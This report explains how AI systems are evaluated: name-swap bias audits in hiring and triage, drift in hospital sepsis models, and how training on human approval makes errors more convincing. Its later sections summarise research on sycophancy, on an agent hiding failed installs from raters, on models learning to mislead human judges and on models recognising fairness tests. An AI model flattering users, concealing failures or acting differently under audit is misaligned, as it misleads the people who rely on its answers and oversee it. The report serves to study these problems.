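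Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons between groups. One or two of these would probably look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and none remained significant. Shortlisting rates for Black-named and White-named job candidates differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data were precise enough to rule out a gap of one point or more in that test.

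*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found little or no bias based on names in four models that screened 210 CVs. The test included Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

The results in medicine are similar but less precise. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex. In the main study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. However, a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

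The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital that tests one model for racial bias and then switches to another could change its patients' treatment far more than the bias would have.

### What a name swap can miss

These results are reassuring about names, but a name swap tests only part of how a hiring tool works. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that showed almost no bias with simple instructions. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over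 men.

Karvonen and Marks used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, so current ones may behave differently. But the recent hiring audits by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran used short, standard instructions. Employers would learn more by testing the tool with their own job descriptions and settings.

Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often didn't match the justifications they gave. A recruiter who reads only the explanation for a low score may therefore learn little about what caused it.

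#### Models that recognise the test

A model might also behave well because it recognises an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, the models tied them every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness in 89% of cases. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so this doesn't prove that they were hiding a preference.

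Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the test by spreading the names across candidates of varying quality. Without being asked, models then described it as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no significant bias. Candidates did gain slightly from appearing first in the list. That effect was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between the two was not statistically reliable. An employer can check for this order effect by resubmitting the list in a different order.

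#### Random changes and differences in tone

AI models sometimes give different answers to the same application. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs when researchers repeated the same request. So if 8% of decisions change after a name swap, the name may have had no effect. A tester can measure this background variation by submitting some unaltered applications twice. Random changes should help both groups about equally, so changes that clearly favor one group are better evidence of bias than the total number of changes.

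A yes-or-no result may also not reflect differences in the text a recruiter reads. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly one million AI-written summaries of CVs with different names. It attributes the name-related differences mainly to how the summaries evaluated candidates rather than to the facts they took from the CVs. Two summaries could list the same jobs and degrees while one sounds more enthusiastic, and a recruiter who sees only one cannot detect the difference.

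#### Clues other than the name

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions about health, salaries and law, signalling the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names usually produced little difference between the answers to Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced more. For some questions, the direction of the gap depended on which signal they used.

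CVs contain clues to race besides names. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details from CVs and added membership of an alumni network. Models treated candidates differently depending on whether the network belonged to a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Changing the name on such a CV would leave that clue in place. A tester can also swap the college, but only if they think of it, and colleges may differ in ways other than the race of their students.

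Karvonen and Marks reduced these biases by changing the model's internal activity. They found a pattern associated with race or gender from the difference in the model's average activity on texts about people from different groups. During screening, they set this pattern to a neutral midpoint for every candidate. The remaining gaps between groups were usually under 1% and always below 2.5%, even when a candidate's college was the only clue to their group. This repair requires access to the model's internal activity, so a vendor might be able to make it but a recruiter could not.

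A paired test of the software also doesn't cover what recruiters do with its recommendations. Recruiters may correct some of the software's bias, as at Jobindex, or add their own. To find out, an employer has to record whom its recruiters finally select and compare selection rates between groups, across enough job openings to include hundreds of candidates in each group.

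## Distribution shift and missed cases

An AI tool can become less accurate after a hospital tests it, even if nobody alters it, because different patients arrive or staff start measuring them differently. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a model and the cases it is now used on.

Of the resulting errors, false alarms are much easier to see than missed cases. Someone has to deal with a false alarm, but when a warning system misses an ill patient, no alert appears, so a clinician has nothing to review.

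### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be what the model receives about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood results. Let *y* be what it predicts, such as whether the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. P(*x*) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, P(*y*) is how common the condition is, and P(*y* given *x*) is how likely a patient with particular inputs is to have the condition.

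P(*x*) changes when a hospital takes in different patients or alters its equipment. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. The signs of disease mean the same in both groups, but the training data contained few young people. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of a breast-screening AI whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI itself had not changed.

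P(*y*) changes when a condition becomes more or less common. Guan and colleagues imagine a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, now in use at a hospital where 20% do. Suppose it gives a patient a 20% risk, which would have been correct at the first hospital. If sepsis looks the same in both places, the patient's odds at the second are

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) ÷ (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.56

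which is a risk of 36%. The first bracket is the model's own estimate, and the other two adjust it for the higher rate of sepsis.

P(*y* given *x*) changes when the same finding comes to mean something else. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that COVID-19 altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many feverish patients now had a virus. A new laboratory test can have a similar effect. A positive result on older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, almost always meant a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many situations.

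These changes often occur together. In the sepsis example, an increase in P(*y*) also raised P(*y* given *x*) from 20% to 36% for the same patient.

### Why the output looks normal

A trained model uses the same formula to convert a patient's measurements into a score until someone updates it, and nothing in the calculation tests whether the formula still fits. When the formula no longer fits, a sepsis score still runs from 0 to 100, and an X-ray tool still names a finding and gives a percentage.

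The percentage offers little protection because it comes from the same formula. The patient above has a 36% risk, but the screen shows 20%, which looks ordinary. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury. A doctor who found the ranking sensible would have had little reason to doubt the percentages.

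### What staff see when accuracy falls

Suppose a hospital uses a warning tool on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 85%. Its specificity, the share of well patients it doesn't flag, is 90%. A distribution shift then lowers sensitivity to 60% but doesn't change specificity.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 42.5 | 30 |
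| Well patients flagged | 95 | 95 |
| All alerts | 137.5 | 125 |
| Ill patients missed | 7.5 | 20 |

The number of missed patients nearly triples, but alerts fall only from about 138 to 125. The number of alerts would typically vary by about 10 between groups of 1,000 patients by chance alone, so staff would be unlikely to notice the drop. The alerts also seem about as accurate as before. About 31% were right before the shift and 24% are right after it, so a nurse who answers ten might find three real cases before and two or three after.

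If specificity had instead fallen from 90% to 80%, false alarms would have doubled from 95 to 190. Staff would probably complain within days, even though the tool would be missing no more patients than before.

Doctors will diagnose many of the missed patients without the tool's help. But one patient with sepsis and no alert is poor evidence that the tool has deteriorated, because it missed some patients even when it worked well. The 12 or 13 extra misses may also be spread across a dozen doctors, with each seeing one.

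A real distribution shift can increase both missed cases and false alarms. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model built on intensive care data from 2008–2010 to patients admitted in 2017–2019. Sensitivity fell by about 9 percentage points and specificity by about 8. Because only 11 of every 100 patients had sepsis, these similar drops meant one more missed case but seven more false alarms per 100 patients than in the earlier period.

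### The alert that Michigan switched off

Epic Systems, a company whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals, released a sepsis warning model in 2018. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute this to false alarms caused by the change in the hospital's patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

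In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. From three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which would raise the share of patients with alerts but not the total number of alerts. The study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because many COVID-19 patients were very ill.

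Michigan's nurses reported getting too many alerts without needing to settle that question. The hospital acted within four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

### Misses that routine use had not exposed

The same model had another fault, which produced no alerts for nurses to complain about. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers applied a definition of sepsis to every stay, including those where the model's score remained low.

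Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays in all, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it correctly flagged, so an alert could have led to earlier treatment for only about 7% of the patients with sepsis.

The model's AUROC was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Such a model will tend to miss the same kinds of cases that clinicians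 tend to miss, so it is a poor way to catch them.

The different definitions explain at least part of the gap between the two sets of figures, so the validation is weak evidence of a shift. It is much stronger evidence that a hospital can use a model without learning what it misses. The model missed these cases before the pandemic, but the hospital paused it because of too many alerts.

### How the revised model performs now

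Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

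Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
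| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Flagged, as a share of all sepsis cases | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same threshold flags different shares of cases at different hospitals. A threshold of 37 flags 60% of the analysed cases at Emory, while Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to flag the same share. The model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

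The last two rows cover patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients, so the researchers excluded them. Counting them as unflagged lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to between 42% and 54%. Some of these patients are probably so ill on arrival that doctors need no alert.

A hospital can catch more cases by lowering the threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, a threshold of 9 flagged 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

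Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden of false alarms, but this may also hide some real ones. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version of a sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston. Using the highest score for each patient, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, flagged 62% of cases and missed 399. The AUROC was only 0.62 when each score was evaluated separately, which is how staff see them. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours after each alert lowered it to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm mutes the alerts that would have appeared nearer the onset of sepsis.

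The number of missed cases also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues found between 2,366 and 5,832 cases in the same 198,494 visits, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. The definition in the four-system study requires clinicians to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the clinicians both missed a patient's sepsis and nobody treated it, the study would not count it as sepsis, so its figures would leave out the miss.

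### Shifts that an expert can see

Clinicians notice some shifts, especially when the input looks or sounds odd. A dermatologist can see a surgeon's ink markings around a mole. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a study in which such markings changed the specificity of a melanoma-detecting AI by up to 40%. A GP can hear an unfamiliar accent. In a hypothetical example from Rotalinti and colleagues, a speech tool trained in one region mistakes other accents for signs of Alzheimer's disease.

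A doctor who looks at the same photograph as the AI, as in the dermatology study, can also judge it without the AI's help. But seeing the ink helps only if the doctor suspects that it affects the AI. Clinicians in the heat-map experiment mostly missed the sign that a model was relying on irrelevant features. Experiments that measure how often experts notice such artefacts are hard to find, so it is uncertain how often experts catch visible shifts.

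Other shifts are invisible to the reviewer. The same supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the hospital switched to data management software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. It also describes a hip-fracture model that depended heavily on the make and model of the X-ray scanner. A radiologist may read images from two scanners equally well and have no reason to think that the AI can't.

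Clinicians often know about a change, such as a ward starting to admit a new type of patient, before it shows up in any statistic. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians report such changes to a hospital committee, which can then check the model. These reports draw on what staff can see, but someone still has to measure the model's accuracy.

### Monitoring without outcomes

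A hospital can monitor a model without knowing which patients turned out to be ill. The hospital compares recent inputs or scores with earlier ones and investigates if they differ by more than chance would explain.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They simulated its use over time and compared patients from the latest 14 days with earlier patients.

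The monitor detected differences between types of hospital and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The monitor also detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, although a comparison that pooled the whole pandemic period showed no shift. A short window can therefore reveal an abrupt change within weeks.

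The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals moved to the more sensitive troponin test. The new test may not have mattered for predicting deaths, but such monitoring can also miss this sort of change. Scores depend only on the inputs and the fixed formula, so if P(*y* given *x*) changes and P(*x*) does not, the scores will be distributed as before, and no amount of data on inputs and scores will reveal the change.

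Subasri and colleagues also updated the model whenever the monitor detected a shift. They report that this raised its AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. That gain is hard to interpret because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing. Yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups reported elsewhere in the study.

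### Monitoring with outcomes

With data on outcomes, a hospital can measure sensitivity directly and detect a fall with far fewer patients. The table shows how many patients the hospital where 5% of patients are ill would need in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It uses the same formula as the earlier hiring tool example.

| Fall in sensitivity | Counting missed cases | Counting alerts only |
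|---|---|---|
| 85% to 60% | about 920 | about 11,400 |
| 85% to 80% | about 18,000 | about 295,000 |

A hospital with 1,000 patients a week could detect the large fall from about one week of outcomes or 11 weeks of alert counts. The small fall would take 18 weeks to detect with outcomes and more than five years with alert counts alone. A monitor that used the full range of scores might do better than one that only counted alerts.

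Outcomes take time to measure. A two-week death rate takes at least two weeks, and Subasri and colleagues used 60 days of past data for each update to allow for delays in obtaining outcomes. The hospital also has to find out what happened to patients without alerts, which takes the most work. A small spot check isn't enough, because a reviewer checking 100 unflagged patients in the example would expect to find about one missed case before the shift and two after it.

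Outcomes can also mislead if the model affects them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates at their four sites did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. Prompt treatment can also prevent the illness the model predicted, which makes a useful alert look false. A hospital can avoid both problems by first running the model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, as Tufts and Mass General Brigham did. Dutta and colleagues checked accuracy weekly during their silent test and found no deterioration in about five and a half months.

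#### Testing with known error rates

Monitoring is often informal. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, object that clinicians tend to check accuracy by hand and only occasionally, so patients may come to harm before anyone detects a decline. They propose two separate statistical tests. One asks whether the data have changed, and the other whether performance has fallen by more than a limit chosen in advance:

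M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here M₀ is performance before deployment, M₁ is performance now, and τ is the largest fall the hospital will accept. The tests need to be separate because the data can change without making the model worse, for example when a clinic gains patients whom the model handles well.

Error rates matter in practice because repeated testing produces false alarms. If a hospital tests a stable model every week at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Staff may then start to ignore the monitor, as they ignore a noisy sepsis alert. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many tests. But their performance test still needs outcomes, and they list the shortage of outcomes as an open problem.

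#### The UK consensus

Rotalinti and colleagues report the consensus of a working group of regulators, clinicians, data scientists and industry representatives, hosted by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK medicines regulator. The group recommends judging a shift by its speed, size, cause and likely harm. An abrupt shift might appear within days or weeks, and a gradual one over five to ten years. The group also advises setting one threshold for a warning and a higher one for action, and revising both as consequences emerge, because harm may become visible only some time after the shift.

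The group suggests looking for the cause by checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether staff now define or record the condition differently. This order is sensible, since a fall in accuracy alone doesn't identify the kind of shift. But the paper is a narrative review and doesn't test whether hospitals that follow its advice find problems sooner.

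The group notes that emerging guidance makes manufacturers mainly responsible for monitoring, while regulators check that suitable processes exist. Many manufacturers may not be ready for this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Even with such surveillance, Michigan would have learned little about its own patients from a manufacturer's average, so a hospital also needs to count the cases its model misses locally.

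## Errors made more convincing by training on human approval

A hospital can count the cases its sepsis model misses because it eventually learns which patients had sepsis. Companies that build chatbots have no such record for most requests, so they train their models partly on what people think of the answers. If those people overlook some kinds of error, training can make those errors more common and harder to notice.

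### How approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers have used it or a variant to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, called a rater, picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. It gives any answer a score, which is much cheaper than asking a person each time.
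4. Developers adjust the first model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, without moving too far from where it started.

If the rater misses an error, the reward model learns to give high scores to answers with that kind of error, and training the AI model on those scores makes such errors more frequent. Training can therefore reinforce both correct answers and errors the rater doesn't notice.

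Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, and raters now accept 50% of them.

| Per 100 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that raters accept | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 15 | 25 |
| All accepted answers | 60 | 70 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 25% | 36% |

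The model is no more accurate than before, but its approval rate has risen from 60% to 70%. A developer who assumed that raters still caught errors as well as before would conclude that accuracy had risen from 50% to about 67%.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with what the user believes even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how step 4 increases it. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer according to

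new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and answers that do so score one point higher than answers that correct it. With β = 1, the model will go along with the mistake about 40% of the time, and with β = 2, about 65%. If the model had never gone along with the mistake, training would have had nothing to amplify.

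Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's false belief to factual questions. For each question, they collected 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made sycophancy more common. On the rest, which were the majority, optimizing for approval in this way made sycophancy rarer.

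Raters may favour answers that agree with the user, either because agreement feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worst when the same person writes the request and rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but the conjecture would apply to a medical tool that learns from doctors' ratings of answers to their own questions.

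RLHF is not the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training. Even models trained only to predict text shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt contained a claim supporting it, and they shifted more when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable person.

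Those early models rarely gave up a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with further training showed this behavior, including versions that had only imitated example answers and had not yet learned from anyone's preferences. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up confident answers about as often as uncertain ones.

An expert who tests an AI's answer by challenging it can be misled when the AI agrees. If a doctor replies that the problem looks more like angina and the tool changes its answer to match, the new answer is poor evidence that the first was wrong. The tool may be repeating the doctor's view, as the supposedly independent diagnosis lists in Everett and colleagues' trial often did. The doctor would learn more by asking again in a new session, without mentioning angina.

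### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour because they didn't see everything the AI did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. Let G be the true value of what the AI did, and G_obs the value a rater would expect after seeing only part of it. The rater's two possible errors are

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

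underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an AI with a reference AI. An AI shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more on average than they do the reference, and it also looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less on average than they do the reference, but its true value is lower. In the second case, the AI gives raters accurate information about its work, but doing so does more harm than good.

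The main theorem compares the AI that is truly best with the AI that looks best to raters, which is the one RLHF aims for. If neither is best by the other's standard, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Moving from the truly best AI to the best-looking one raises average G_obs (how good the AI looks to raters) and lowers average G (how good it actually is). Average G_obs minus average G equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so this difference can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

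The paper illustrates this with an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log of messages. The values below are invented.

| What the agent does | True value | What the rater sees | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A: fails and shows the error | −5 | An error message | −5 |
| Task A: fails and hides the error | −6 | Nothing | −1.2 |
| Task B: succeeds with the normal log | 10 | Nothing | 5 |
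| Task B: succeeds with a very long log | 8 | Proof of success | 8 |

In task A, a rater who sees no message thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent never tried (worth 0) and a 20% chance that it hid a failure (worth −6), which averages −1.2. Hiding the error, a form of deceptive inflation, therefore scores better than showing it unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

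In task B, the software prints nothing when it installs correctly. A rater who sees an empty log thinks it equally likely that the agent succeeded (worth 10) or never tried (worth 0), so the log scores 5 on average. A very long log removes the doubt but wastes the rater's time, so it is worth only 8. RLHF still favours the long log over the empty one, an error called overjustification. If the rater instead thought an empty log was more than 80% likely to mean success, it would score higher than the long one, but an agent that skipped the work would score as well as one that did it.

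The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and training that fully succeeds, so it gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm the rater's beliefs about unseen events. In four small tests, the agent found the best behaviour three times (once by luck, in their view), while standard RLHF never did. This would be hard to do for a real product because nobody knows exactly what a rater believes.

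Similar problems could arise with professional tools. If raters grade a scribe's notes without hearing the consultations, a note that omits an unclear remark may look better than one that marks it as inaudible. A legal memo padded with unnecessary citations could win approval in the same way as the long log.

### An experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing to people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They applied RLHF to two small models, one for reading questions and one for programming, and had people judge answers from before and after the training. The raters didn't know which version had written an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements.

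For the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (usually words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes and access to the passage. For the programming task, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program. They could run the program and write their own tests.

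Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed each problem's two easiest tests, to imitate the raters, who in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. They counted a program as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

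| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements by raters | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance on the questions that both versions got wrong. It rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setting and 18.3 in programming. Raters in the first setting were wrong more often than chance.

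Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more errors with the version trained on human approval than with the earlier one. Lower effort does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written after the training.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward its inventions sounded more plausible and its arguments contradicted themselves less. The programs became more tangled, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, a program written after training passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program written by the model before training passed 58.3% of the full set, though it failed the rater's first test.

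Access to the model's internals didn't help much in catching these errors. A detector that read a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on models trained on human approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

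### Bugs in the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this experiment and found what they consider major bugs in its code. They describe the bugs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog post track).

They became suspicious when they reran the reading task and the trained models chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They discovered that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The original paper mentions neither limitation.

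The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result, but they did not rerun that task.

They reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. The original code reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%.

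One of Chandna and colleagues' own runs doesn't fit their explanation that the missing text alone caused the original pattern. When they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompts may have been enough to remove the pattern. The missing text does clearly explain why the model couldn't become more accurate.

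The critique by Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the original study's three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors would be. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' ratings. But they doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

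#### The original authors' reply

The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They had not prompted the models to deceive or directly rewarded deception. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and said that many companies also shorten texts because training on long ones is expensive.

Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so a reward model that ignores the story may not be so different from the raters it imitates. This argument is less convincing for the model being trained, because a professional tool normally receives the document it has to answer questions about. A model that rarely sees the relevant passage can't earn much more approval by being right, so it has to earn it by arguing more persuasively.

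#### What the two studies support together

Wen and colleagues' results with human evaluators are good evidence that optimizing for approval can make wrong answers more convincing when the model has little chance of becoming more accurate, but they are weak evidence about how much this happens in a well-built system. The corrected run suggests that when a model can earn approval by being right, training will mostly teach it to be right.

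Greater accuracy could outweigh more persuasive errors. Suppose the corrected model's wrong answers became as convincing as Wen and colleagues measured for this type of reward, so that raters accepted 70.2% of them instead of 46.7%. Wrong answers would fall from 51 to 28 per 100, and raters would accept about 20 of them instead of about 24, even though each one would be harder to catch.

Professional tools sometimes lack the information needed for a correct answer, for example when an AI scribe's microphone missed a sentence or a legal database lacks the relevant decision. The original experiment may be a better guide to those cases than to a tool's average performance.

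### Newer tests of the same incentive

Several studies from 2025 also suggest that training on human approval makes errors more convincing, though none repeats the comparison of human judgements before and after RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested AI assistants in 2,400 scenarios and found that RLHF significantly increased statements made without regard for the truth. These include unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

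In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose 6.3% in the marketing test while deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, and votes rose 4.9% in the election test while disinformation rose 22.3%. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real customers might have reacted differently from the simulated ones.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%, but where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. The trade-off may be smaller in professional tools, because the aim in these experiments was to change people's political views, while a doctor or lawyer who approves an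 answer is usually trying to judge whether it is correct.

### Errors where reviewers are weakest

Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves or even rewards the rest. Halving the total number of errors this way may therefore not halve the number that escape review, though it roughly would if training removed errors regardless of whether reviewers notice them.

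In the hospital example from the start, the AI scribe's notes contained 140 plain errors and 60 hidden ones. The doctors corrected 126 of the plain errors but only 3 of the hidden ones. If the vendor trains the scribe on the doctors' edits, the other 57 hidden errors enter the training data as text that a doctor approved.

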